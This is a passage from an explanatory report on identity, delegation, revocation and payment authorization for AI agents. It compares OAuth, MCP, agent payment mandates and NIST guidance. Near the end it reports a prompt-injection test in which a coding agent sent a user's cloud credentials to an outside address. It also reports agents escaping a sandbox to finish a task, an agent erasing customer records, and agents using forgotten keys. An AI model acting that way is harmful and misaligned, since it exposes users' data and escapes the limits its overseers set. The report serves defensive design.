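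The finished token is normally a bearer token, and it identifies the host application. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that two hundred agents behind one host would share one client identity, so an investigator could identify the application that misused a token but not the agent. Tigera sells security software and has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this gap, but MCP's maintainers described much the same limitation on the Model Context Protocol blog in August. They wrote that authorization assumes a person is approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents acting for someone who isn't present.

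For companies, an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization replaces the separate approvals with ID-JAG. The Model Context Protocol blog announced in June 2026 that the extension was stable, with Okta as the first identity provider, support in Claude and Visual Studio Code, and servers from companies including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. Administrators get central control and one audit trail, but access follows the employee's existing groups and roles. Unless someone adds narrower rules for agents, a clerk who may pay $500 would presumably get an agent with the same permission, and the middle row of the table above would disappear.

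### Stopping an agent

Revocation means cancelling access before it would have expired. Here is a morning on which the clerk changes their mind:

- At 10:00 the clerk approves the invoice agent. It gets an access token valid for 60 minutes and a refresh token, which it can use to get further access tokens without asking again.
- At 10:50 the agent exchanges its access token for a sub-agent's token, also valid for 60 minutes.
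- At 10:54 the agent submits a batch of payments.
- At 10:55 the clerk presses "stop".

The button stops the harness from requesting more actions from the model. The tokens remain valid because the authorization server receives no notice that the task has ended. The agent's access token works until 11:00, the sub-agent's until 11:50, and the refresh token perhaps for weeks. Anyone who has copied these tokens can keep using them. If the sub-agent runs on another machine and does not receive the stop message, it continues working.

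The clerk could instead cancel the agent's access at the authorization server. The server then rejects the refresh token, but the access token may still work, depending on how the payments service checks it. A service that validates signed tokens by itself will accept this one until 11:00, unless it is notified of the cancellation some other way. A service that checks each token with the authorization server, a method called introspection, can refuse the next request. Introspection cuts off access sooner, but it requires an extra call, and the service stops working if it can't reach the server.

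The sub-agent's token is harder to cancel. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A company can build a system that passes cancellations on, but the standard doesn't provide one. Without such a system, the sub-agent keeps its access until 11:50, 55 minutes after the clerk tried to stop it. Changes to limits are delayed in the same way. If the company had cut the agent's limit to $150 at 10:30, a token issued at 10:00 would still have the $200 limit.

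Revoking every token at 10:55 would still not stop the batch of payments. The payments service checked the token at 10:54 and may not check it again while it works through the batch. The agent's process also keeps running and may hold credentials for other services. To stop the spending, an operator has to revoke the agent's tokens, cancel the queued payments, block the agent at the payments service and end its processes. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap warns of a related problem, that the protocol's several ways of handling long-running work could end up without a shared method of cancellation.

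Part of the remedy is faster notification. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider tell other systems that it has ended a session or that an agent's risk level has changed. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to stop using cached tokens and decisions that the notice makes invalid. But subscribing is optional, and services that haven't subscribed don't receive the notices. The problem is worse with macaroons and similar tokens, because the issuer may not know that a copy with narrower permissions exists.

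Another remedy is to limit how much an agent can do before the cancellation reaches the service. South suggests tokens valid for a fixed number of operations, since an agent can do a great deal in a short time. At five requests a second, the sub-agent could make 55 × 60 × 5 = 16,500 requests between 10:55 and 11:50. A token valid for 20 operations would limit it to 20, however late the cancellation arrives. The service has to keep the count, which makes tokens that work without a central server somewhat less appealing.

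South also separates revocation from de-provisioning. An agent whose tokens have been revoked may still be registered and able to request new ones. De-provisioning deletes the agent's identity at the central provider, tells connected services to remove it from their access lists, and transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned. This is excessive when a clerk has changed their mind about one batch of payments, but cancelling the current tokens is not enough when an attacker has taken over the agent.

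### What was solved in 2025, and what has changed since

According to South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, existing methods work well when an employee is present while an assistant uses several tools inside a single company. The assistant might query the customer database, update a project tracker and search internal documents. One identity provider manages the identities of everyone involved, administrators set the permissions, and existing OAuth flows authorize the assistant. The paper describes these methods as inadequate when the work crosses company boundaries, continues after the user has left, or involves a chain of agents or a group of users.

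For absent users, South proposes Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an OpenID standard in which the agent asks the authorization server to contact the user separately, for example by phone notification. The agent can continue with other parts of the task while it waits. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the same standard with more reservations, because it fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises mid-task. They also insist that a click on "allow" in the agent's own window does not count as authorization until the server has turned it into a grant, because otherwise the payments service would have to rely on the agent's claim that the clerk had clicked.

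When agents delegate to other agents, token exchange and macaroons can both produce the read-only token in the last row of the table. But no one has solved how to prove the whole chain of delegation to a service that trusts none of the intermediate parties, or how to revoke that chain once it exists.

Agents that serve several people have less to build on, because OAuth was designed for software that acts for one person at a time. South's example is a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may repeat that data to everyone in the channel. One fix is to let it disclose only what every reader may see:

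{salaries, budgets, plans} ∩ {budgets, plans} ∩ {plans} = {plans}

The three sets could belong to the officer, a sales manager and a contractor. The calculation is simple, but its result changes whenever someone joins, and a newcomer may be able to scroll back to older answers. The calculation also covers only what the agent discloses. If the contractor asks the agent to move money between budgets, the agent should consider whether the contractor has the authority to do that, regardless of who else is reading. South thinks finer-grained access rules can help, but expects complications in any implementation.

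The idea of a credential that names both user and agent predates the current wave of AI agents, since the "act" claim dates from 2020. In January 2025, South, Marro and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which the OpenID Foundation paper cites for the move from impersonation to delegation. They proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard for logging people in, with one token that describes the agent and another that records what the user has delegated to it. They also proposed using software to translate permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people could audit.

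The first of these proposals has had more success than the second, though progress is uneven:

| Problem in October 2025 | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| MCP clients could register without a link to any accountable party | MCP has deprecated that method and prefers a published description of the client |
| Employees had to approve each tool separately | Enterprise-Managed Authorization is stable, but optional |
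| Tokens named the acting agent in different ways | McGuinness has proposed a common format in a draft |
| Sub-agents had no standard way to get narrower authority in MCP | MCP's maintainers plan work on it; the next version is due on 30 March 2027 |
| One agent could not properly serve several users | The MCP roadmap lists no work on it |

Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect someone to translate it into access requirements before the agent requests a token, but their draft doesn't cover how. The invoice agent that renewed a subscription went wrong at this step, because "keep the invoices moving" could reasonably include paying for the document-signing service or exclude signing any contract. South suggests that a model could draft the precise rule and ordinary software could enforce it. The limits would then hold even if the agent later misread its instructions.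 But the rule itself could be wrong if the model misread the instructions when drafting it, so the clerk would need to see both the rule and the original request before approving the rule.

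## Identity between organisations and on the open web

The clerk, the invoice agent and the payments service all belonged to one company, so its administrators could register the agent and one server could issue its tokens. Now suppose a customer, Mira, asks her personal agent to buy walking boots. One company makes the agent, a second runs the shop and a third issued her card. The three companies share no registry where the shop could look up the agent, and the shop may never have dealt with it before.

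Personal agents such as Meta's Muse work through accounts that the user connects. If Mira's agent signs in with her password and clicks through the shop's pages, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from Mira. The website of the Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard led by Meta and the software company Sierra, describes two extremes today, in which a company shuts agents out or an agent logs in under its user's name with all of that user's powers. In the second case, an agent that Mira sent to buy boots could also change her delivery address, and the shop's records would have the flaw that NIST criticises in shared developer accounts. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, says that services lack a reliable common way to verify who authorized an action, under what conditions and with what limits.

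### When the customer already has an account

The Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) offers several levels of access between blocking the agent and letting it act as the user. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, describes a visit under the October draft. The agent first fetches a file from a fixed address on the shop's website. The file lists the ways to sign in and connect. The agent can check stock as a guest. If it needs Mira's account, she can sign in on the shop's own page through OAuth and choose read-only or write access.

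Under the Personal Agent Protocol, the shop's own login system establishes that an existing customer approved the access, so no outside party has to vouch for anyone. The shop can refuse changes from a read-only agent, but write access is still broad. When version 1.0 came out in November, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still only planned, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum.

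The same post reports that every Shopify store publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse looks for one on every site it visits. But on 17 November the files at three Shopify stores and at the company Mercury still followed version 0.4, so an agent built only for the new, incompatible version 1.0 could not have used them.

### Agent cards and signed requests

A shop that has no account for Mira needs other evidence. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced so that agents from different makers can exchange work, uses agent cards. An agent card is a file that lists an agent's name, skills, address and accepted login methods. The agent's operator publishes the card and can sign it, so that a reader with the right public key can check that nobody has altered it.

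An operator that signs its own card is vouching for itself, and a fraudster can do the same. The card also describes the agent that receives a task, so it helps Mira's agent find the shop's agent more than it helps the shop recognise Mira's. Otsuka and colleagues say A2A provides discovery and integrity but leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols.

Signed web requests identify the caller. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own web domain and signs each request with the matching private key, using an IETF standard called HTTP Message Signatures. The signature can cover the shop's address and an expiry time. The shop fetches the public key, verifies the signature and learns which domain's operator is responsible for the request. The signature is much better evidence of identity than the browser name that programs traditionally send. But the shop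 still can't tell from the signature whether Mira asked for anything, or whether the operator is honest.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses the second of these gaps. It also uses signed requests, and Visa vouches for the agents it has approved, so a shop can rely on Visa's judgment instead of investigating every agent's maker. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) describes the protocol as proof of an agent's identity, and treats whether the customer has permitted the agent to act on an account as a separate question.

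### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

A decentralised identifier is a name that leads to a document listing public keys. Its owner can prove control of the name by signing with a matching private key, without an account at a central identity provider. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about whoever holds such a name. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) describes an issuer that signs the credential, a holder that presents it and a verifier that checks it. Mira's bank could issue a credential confirming that she is a customer, and the shop could verify the bank's signature without contacting the bank.

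An agent adds a fourth role, the delegate. Saavedra Martinez proposes a separate signed object, a delegation grant, in which Mira would name the agent and limit what it may do. The shop's check then becomes a function with five inputs:

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

C is the set of credentials, π is the proof that the agent controls the right keys, and Δ is the chain of grants leading back to someone the shop trusts. P is the shop's policy, including which issuers it accepts, and S is recent information about revocation. If Mira cancelled the grant yesterday, an up-to-date S makes the result false even though the bank's credential is genuine. The design is a conceptual framework, and its use of a blockchain is optional.

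Most of the difficulty is in P. Anyone can create any number of decentralised identifiers, so an identifier alone shows only that the same key holder has come back. The shop still needs a list of issuers it trusts, which is another kind of registry. Saavedra Martinez also acknowledges that these identifiers come in several types with different sources of trust, and that credentials use incompatible formats.

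Engineers continue to propose new protocols for agent identity. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) combines decentralised identifiers with signed delegation chains. *The Agent Enrollment Protocol* (Kavian, 2026) is narrower and covers how an agent finds out what a service requires, enrols and obtains credentials for a session. Both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF.

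Governments could supply the trusted issuer. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and a project called WE BUILD see the European Union's digital identity wallets as part of the basis for trusting agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the wallets are meant for citizens. A wallet could therefore give a shop good evidence about Mira, but the shop would need separate evidence about the software acting for her.

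### One purchase, from mandate to merchant

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's permission in a mandate, a signed statement that the shop and the payment companies can check. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe AP2's mandates as tied to the contents of a transaction by a hash and to a particular key. In simplified form, Mira's purchase could go like this:

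1. Mira tells her agent to buy walking boots in size 39, for at most $150 including delivery, by Friday. Her phone displays these limits, and she approves them with her fingerprint. The phone signs a mandate containing the limits and the agent's public key.
2. The agent finds a pair at $139 with free delivery. The shop sends a signed description of the order, with the item, total and delivery date.
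3. The agent computes a hash of that description and signs it with its own private key. It sends the result to the shop with Mira's mandate.
4. The shop checks the evidence and passes what is needed to the payment companies, which make their own checks before approving the charge. The agent gets a receipt.

The shop's part of step 4 consists of several comparisons:

| The shop checks | Example of what it would catch |
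|---|---|
| Mira's signature on the mandate | Somebody raised the limit to $500 |
| The agent's signature against the key in the mandate | Another agent copied the mandate |
| The hash against the shop's own order | The agent approved a different order |
| The order against the limits | The total is $160, or delivery is on Monday |

If the shop then adds $8 for insurance, the total of $147 is still within Mira's limit, but the hash no longer matches, so the agent has to approve the new order. Mira could instead wait for the final order and sign it herself, which gives stronger evidence of what she agreed to but loses some of the convenience of having an agent.

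Somebody still has to vouch that the signing key on the phone is Mira's, most naturally her bank, her card issuer or a wallet provider. With Visa's protocol, the shop could also check that Visa recognises the agent. An approved agent may still be acting without permission if it has no mandate, and a hijacked agent can present a valid one. If a malicious product page persuades the agent to choose poor boots at $149, every check in the table still passes.

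The shop's checks also can't show whether the agent has used the mandate elsewhere. Suppose it sends the mandate to two shops at once, for orders of $139 and $145. Each order is below $150, but Mira pays $284. Neither shop can see the other's order, so a payment company or another shared service has to record that the mandate has been used. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that adds a rule to AP2 that each mandate can be used only once.

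### FIDO and the card companies

In April 2026 Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework it developed with Google. FIDO's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using both as a starting point. A new group on agent authentication had chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI at launch. FIDO wants to let users give agents phishing-resistant instructions without revealing their passwords, and to let services verify that an agent acts for an authenticated user within set limits.

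FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both groups as still developing their specifications. On 18 September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it. A shop can adopt parts of the contributed designs now, but FIDO may change them.

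EMVCo, the technical body for card payment specifications, has released a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), its "Intent Services" would let the parties to a payment record and look up what the consumer authorized, before, during and after the transaction. This could help a bank settle a dispute over Mira's boots, because today the bank doesn't routinely receive her instructions to the agent. EMVCo may also develop checks to identify agents and a marker showing that an agent took part.

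Consumers seem cautious about letting agents pay. In a PYMNTS survey, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorize a payment. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. That seems likely, since the protocols do different jobs, but a shop may then have to verify several kinds of evidence for a single purchase.

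### Identifiers for AI systems, and privacy

Payment mandates cover a narrow case. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier and information that others could look up before dealing with it. The identifier could show an investigator whom to ask after an incident, or show someone facing a malfunctioning agent whom to contact to shut it down. Blackburn and colleagues summarise the purpose as linking instances to accountable parties.

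The privacy objection is that an identifier for an agent can easily become an identifier for its user. If Mira's agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a job site and the boot shop, the three can combine their records. A single delivery address is then enough to attach her name to all of those records, even if none of them included it at first.

One way to protect users' privacy is to identify only the agent's maker, which a signed web request can do. Thousands of users then share a key, so a shop learns little about any one of them. But after a fraud, the shop has to ask the maker which user was involved, and the maker may not have kept records or be willing to share them. Giving the agent a different identifier for each site is a compromise. A shop can recognise a returning agent and block it, but a pharmacy sees an unrelated identifier for the same agent.

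Cryptography can also limit what a credential reveals. Saavedra Martinez gives the example of a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that they are over 18 without disclosing a birth date. Checking for revocation can also reveal information. If every shop asks Mira's bank whether her credential is still valid, the bank learns which shops she visits. Publishing the status of many credentials in one list avoids this, since a shop can download the whole list and look up the entry it needs.

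These replies work well against shops that share records with each other, but less well against companies that sit between customers and shops. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, warns that whoever sees sessions across many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can see, which could support targeted advertising and price discrimination. Mira's agent has to know where it shops, whatever name it uses there. If its maker keeps that history on its own servers, hiding her identity from the shops doesn't hide it from the maker. Limits on what the maker may store and sell would protect her better.

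### Checking authority at the moment of payment

An agent's credential may go out of date between the time the agent receives it and the time a payment is made. *Provable Authority*, a design by the company ChainIT, places the decisive check just before the payment goes to the bank or card network. The check applies to people and organisations as well as agents.

The agent can propose a payment, but its session credential cannot authorize one. Software outside the model builds an exact description of the transaction, including the payee, destination account and amount, and computes a hash of it. The software checks the transaction against current permissions and obtains human approval if company policy requires it. If the transaction passes, the software issues a single-use credential for that transaction. The component in front of the payment system recomputes the hash from the actual payment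 instruction and uses up the credential. If somebody has changed the destination account since the approval, the hashes differ and the payment stops.

The design also reserves money before authorizing a payment. In the paper's example, a procurement agent may pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Two $4,000 proposals arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly limit is left. If the system checked the balance for both before paying either, it would spend $8,000. Instead, it reserves $4,000 for the first proposal, which leaves $1,000, so the second fails. A $50,000 proposal for a new vendor is outside the agent's authority, so the finance director and a second authorized person must approve the same hash. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's limits.

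Revocation depends on how recent the information is. Blackburn and colleagues accept a stored status only if

current time − time of status ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the company's policy)

This would mean a fresh decision for each payment by the invoice agent, whose batch kept running after the clerk tried to stop it at 10:55. If the clerk revoked the agent's authority at that time and the smaller limit was five minutes, payments could continue on old information until almost 11:00. With a live check, the system would refuse the next payment. High-risk payments, such as those to a new payee, always need the live check.

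The main advance over an ordinary access token is that current authority, remaining budget and the exact instruction must all agree before the payment goes out. But ChainIT is describing its own design, and the paper reports no tests. Existing bank and card systems don't generally accept such credentials, so each needs an adapter. Outsiders also have to trust ChainIT's signing keys and status services. The paper lists frauds that the design would not eliminate, such as an authorized person approving a false invoice or a compromised agent using a key it still has access to.

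## The case for identity first

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify AI agents. Those who favor building identity first answer that several other protections cannot work until a company can tell its agents apart. The easiest way to check this is to remove the identities and see which protections stop working.

A company might have ten agents that all log in to its main business system with the same API key. One registers new suppliers, another pays invoices, a third scores job applications, and the rest do similar office work.

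### Ten agents, one key

An administrator can attach permissions only to something the system recognises, which here is the shared key, so the key needs every permission that any of the ten agents needs. If each agent needs three permissions and none overlap, the key carries 30, and each agent has 27 it doesn't need. If the company adds an eleventh agent to delete old customer records, the other ten can delete them too. Companies usually have different people add suppliers and pay them, so that a single dishonest employee can't invent a supplier and send it money. If two agents do these jobs with a shared key, either agent can do both.

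The shared key also makes it expensive to cut off one agent. Say that stopping an agent for an afternoon costs $1,000 in lost work, and that leaving a misbehaving one running would cost $20,000. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, a manager with a separate key for each agent should cancel the suspect's key whenever

p × $20,000 > $1,000

so a probability just above 5% is enough. Cancelling the shared key stops all ten agents and costs $10,000, so the manager should wait until the alarm is more than 50% likely to be real. The dollar amounts are invented, but the threshold rises tenfold whatever they are. The manager could end the suspect's process instead, but that would do nothing about a thief who had copied the key.

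The manager may not know which agent to suspect, because the log shows the same key beside every action. Network addresses might narrow the search, unless all ten agents run on one server. The agents' own records might help, but they are poor evidence if somebody has tampered with the agent. NIST considers this loss of accountability especially serious for financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

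Monitoring suffers as well. A behaviour baseline is a record of what an agent normally does, which security staff use to pick out unusual activity. Suppose each agent makes about 100 requests an hour, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of 20, and one agent doubles its rate to 200. Measured against that agent's own baseline, the rise is 5 standard deviations, and almost any alarm would go off. If the ten agents vary independently, their combined traffic averages 1,000 requests an hour with a standard deviation of

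20 × √10 ≈ 63

and the same rise is only about 1.6 standard deviations. If the variation follows a bell curve, a rise that large happens by chance about once every 18 hours.

Unusual kinds of request are also easy to miss under a shared key. The agent that scores job applications has no reason to open supplier records, but if it did, nobody could distinguish those requests from the payment agent's ordinary work. 1Password, which sells password management software, wants authentication and authorization to adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes, which would require a baseline for each agent. A baseline is not much use for an erratic agent, though. With a standard deviation of 80 instead of 20, a doubled rate would be only 1.25 standard deviations above the agent's average.

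All four controls depend on identity, but ten ordinary API keys, one per agent, would meet most of that need. The company could then set separate permissions, cancel one agent's access, trace log entries to an agent and compute baselines without SPIFFE or any attestation. It would need stronger methods to be confident that the program using an agent's key is that agent, and not another agent or an attacker who copied the key. The argument therefore very strongly supports giving each agent a distinct identity, and less strongly supports the more elaborate ways of proving it.

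### NIST's version

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who wrote NIST's post of 27 August 2026, present most of the identity problems of agents as old ones. They warn against five practices:

| Practice | What can go wrong | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an agent a person's credentials | Nobody can show who acted | Separate identifiers and credentials, tied to the agent's user or operator |
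| Using long-lived keys and tokens | Copies left in configuration files and logs work for anyone | Short-lived, narrow tokens, with DPoP against theft |
| Granting broad access | The agent takes an unexpected route and deletes data | Finer permissions, for example through Rich Authorization Requests |
| Running agents under local user accounts | The agent impersonates the user and has the user's full access | A hardened harness or a sandbox |
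| Relying heavily on human approval | People click "allow" without thinking | Approving a plan of action in advance |

Fisher and Galluzzo compare the last practice with a known attack on employee logins, in which a criminal sends approval requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. They also point to elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask its user for more information. An agent could use it to ask for a password, although MCP's rules warn against requesting sensitive information this way.

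According to the post, companies can already build on OAuth 2.0, SPIFFE, X.509 certificates and signed tokens. WIMSE and ID-JAG are still emerging, and Fisher and Galluzzo expect even the established standards to need changes before they suit agents well. The post also recommends draft guidance on managing tokens, and on 15 September NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The OpenID Foundation (2026) is more cautious, describing the identity layer as "still maturing in its use and deployment" in comments to a separate NIST inquiry.

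NIST's readiness claim applies mainly inside companies, because a business dealing with the public has little or no control over its customers' agents. Fisher and Galluzzo expect customers to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy to use.

The post recommends that companies review their existing identity systems before they scale up their agents, and this review has to include accounts that have nothing to do with agents. A forgotten administrator key might go unused for years among busy employees, but Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent trying to finish its task may find and use it, even if the agent's own permissions are narrow. In this version of the argument, putting identity first starts with cleaning up the accounts a company already has.

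The same warning shows why identity and permissions are not enough. For agents on people's own machines, NIST suggests a tightly controlled container, where an agent can run code and terminal commands but has limited contact with anything outside. This makes it much harder for the agent to find a forgotten key elsewhere on the machine. The post treats identity as a foundation, not a complete defence, and a company that followed all of its advice would also build some enforcement.

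### The concept paper and the planned demonstration

The post belongs to a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a demonstration of this kind for agents. The paper focuses on identifying agents, authorizing them, delegating users' access rights to them, logging their actions, and tracking the prompts and data behind those actions.

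The possible test cases are office assistants, security agents and software development agents, all inside an organisation. The paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so the first results would help with the invoice agent but not with Mira's shopping agent. It also asks which controls could limit the damage after a prompt injection, which assumes that identity will not prevent every injection.

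The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a conference talk. Khoury and Cerda, writing for the security company Pindrop, strongly support it in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) goes beyond identity and proposes that agents should need a certificate of safe behaviour, linked to insurance, before they can act in sensitive settings.

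Attribit ID's *The NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* criticises the proposal for leaving out revocation as a stage in an agent's life. The criticism is only partly fair. None of the proposal's five focus areas is about retiring an agent, but it includes a question about how to revoke agents' keys and lists SCIM, a standard that administrators could use to create, update and revoke identities across several systems.

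Some respondents would profit from the approach they recommend. SpruceID, for example, which submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds identity wallets and credential software. Fisher and Galluzzo drew the topics of their August post from public comments and talks with industry, so vendors' agreement with NIST is not independent evidence that NIST is right.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a separate request for information on agent security in general. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of the filings, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others as supporting unique, verifiable credentials, scoped authorization and fast revocation. It lists least privilege and sandboxing as a separate theme. Respondents can therefore broadly agree that agents need identities and still disagree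 about what to build first.

The demonstration is still at an early stage. In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper has "AI".) The centre had published a summary of the responses and was accepting further comments on a rolling basis. Galluzzo's summary also refers to a planned demonstration. NIST has continued its series of posts with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), but companies are still waiting for the practice guide, which is to include example systems built in the centre's laboratories.

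PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to Doug Cossa, a federal intelligence official, the US government too has no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity.

### The claim that there is no other kind of agent security

*Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) goes much further than NIST: "Agent security is identity and authorization security. There is no other kind." The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the article in April as the last of a seven-part series. Kolhe traces six kinds of failure to one cause, which is that identity and authorization systems still treat agents like users.

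Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, and the biography under the article calls that business "a $100M+ opportunity". Cisco, which also sells identity products, sponsored VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), which calls for giving an agent a verifiable identity and narrow permissions before it touches a production system. In it, Matt Caulfield of Cisco contrasts the weeks or months that employers spend checking a new employee with the minutes they spend on an agent. The comparison is reasonable, but neither company has much incentive to tell customers that a firewall might help them more in the short term.

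Kolhe's claim combines identity with authorization, and much of its support concerns authorization. The article lists five properties of a good system:

- Tracing every action to an accountable person depends on identity.
- Cancelling an agent's access when its owner leaves also depends on identity, because somebody has to know which agents that person owned.
- Reducing permissions at each delegation is authorization.
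- Checking permissions again when circumstances change is authorization too.
- Using open standards applies to both.

The failures have even more to do with authorization. Kolhe's series builds on use cases from South's paper for the OpenID Foundation, which presents them as examples of "robust agent authorization". In one failure from Kolhe's article, a coding agent erased 1,206 customer records. If the agent had carried a perfect certificate, the log would have recorded its identity correctly, but with the same permissions the agent could still have erased the records.

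In a comment under NIST's August post, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argues that an identified agent still needs recognised authority for each consequential action. Some identity vendors seem to be moving in this direction. *AI agents expose the gap between identity and authority* (McConvey, 2026) reports that three are focusing on continuous trust and authorization.

Kolhe makes a better case for the identity half when discussing security tools that share no information. A token vault doesn't record which agent delegated to which, and a gateway that filters requests doesn't record what the user originally wanted. If both recorded the same agent identifier, an investigator could combine their logs.

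Whether Kolhe is right that agent security has no other part depends on what Kolhe means by authorization. If the word covers every decision about what an agent may do, it includes sandboxes and payment caps. The claim is then nearly true by definition, but it gives no reason to buy an identity system before a firewall. If the word covers only the permissions in a company's login systems, the claim is false, because a firewall can stop an agent without using those systems.

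### The cost of adding identities later

Kolhe also argues that if a company waits six months, it will accumulate forgotten credentials and undocumented delegations, and by then "remediation dwarfs prevention".

Replacing the shared key shows why this could be true. Engineers would have to find every copy of the key, including those in the configuration files and logs that NIST mentions. They would have to work out what access each agent needs, issue ten new credentials, change ten agents that people are using, and cancel the old key without stopping a program they had overlooked. Past requests would be the most useful evidence of what each agent needs, but because the agents share a key, the log shows only which permissions were used, not which agent used them.

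However, starting early avoids only part of the work. If the ten agents used six services, the company would have to set up 10 × 6 = 60 connections whether it started now or later. Starting now means it doesn't have to search for old copies, work out who uses what, and repair anything that breaks.

Kolhe gives no figures for this difference. The article says that "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval, adds $670,000 to the cost of an average breach, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of replacing credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo expect scale to make existing gaps worse, but they don't estimate the expense either. The retrofit argument makes good engineering sense, but how much more retrofitting would cost is unknown.

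Early builders may also have to redo some work, because MCP and the WIMSE drafts are still changing. As a simple compromise, they could give every agent its own key from the first day, even an ordinary one, and store all the keys in one place where an engineer can replace them. Engineers could then see from the logs what each agent uses, which would make a later move to certificates easier.

### Controls that work without a name

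The main objection to putting identity first is that some controls don't depend on it. The company could put its ten agents on one server and add a network rule that lets the server contact only three approved addresses. If one of the agents followed a planted instruction to send customer records to a stranger's website, the rule would block the connection. This would work even if the agents still shared a key, or if the agent had never been registered. Attribit ID similarly recommends limiting what an agent can reach at the network layer.

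Defenders of identity can reply that such a rule treats all ten agents alike. If the payment agent needs to contact the bank, the bank's address has to be on the approved list, and the agent that scores job applications can contact the bank too. To give the agents different rules, the company has to tell them apart. It could put each one in its own container with its own list, but it would still have to know which agent is in which container.

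This reply is only partly right. A label in the deployment settings is enough to put the right agent in the right container, without the agent proving its identity to another system. The dependence argument therefore shows that a company needs to distinguish its agents wherever their permissions should differ, but not that it needs credentials for each agent before it can block something no agent should do. None of the ten agents has any reason to send customer records to an unknown website, so one rule can forbid it for all of them immediately. But only one of them should be paying suppliers, and the bank can't enforce that while all ten use the same key.

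## The case for enforcement first

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by emailing an employee a prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to open the file containing the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs.

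No login check would have caught this, because the employee and the agent were both genuine and the agent was doing what its user had asked. The argument for enforcement first starts from cases like this one, where an agent that someone has misled still authenticates correctly and passes identity checks while the harm happens. A network rule against unknown addresses would have blocked the upload, whichever agent attempted it and whatever the agent had read.

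Defenders of putting identity first could answer that under NIST's advice, the file would have held a short-lived key instead of a long-lived one, perhaps one that only works on the employee's machine. That would have helped with this prompt, but an attacker could have used a similar prompt to steal source code or customer records, which are useful without a key.

Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Anthropic reports that attacks on its older Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. Newer models do better, but Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment of 100 agents in which nearly all met the conditions for being taken over by a single hostile document. Some failures don't involve an attacker, and Anthropic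 has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

### Sandboxes and network limits

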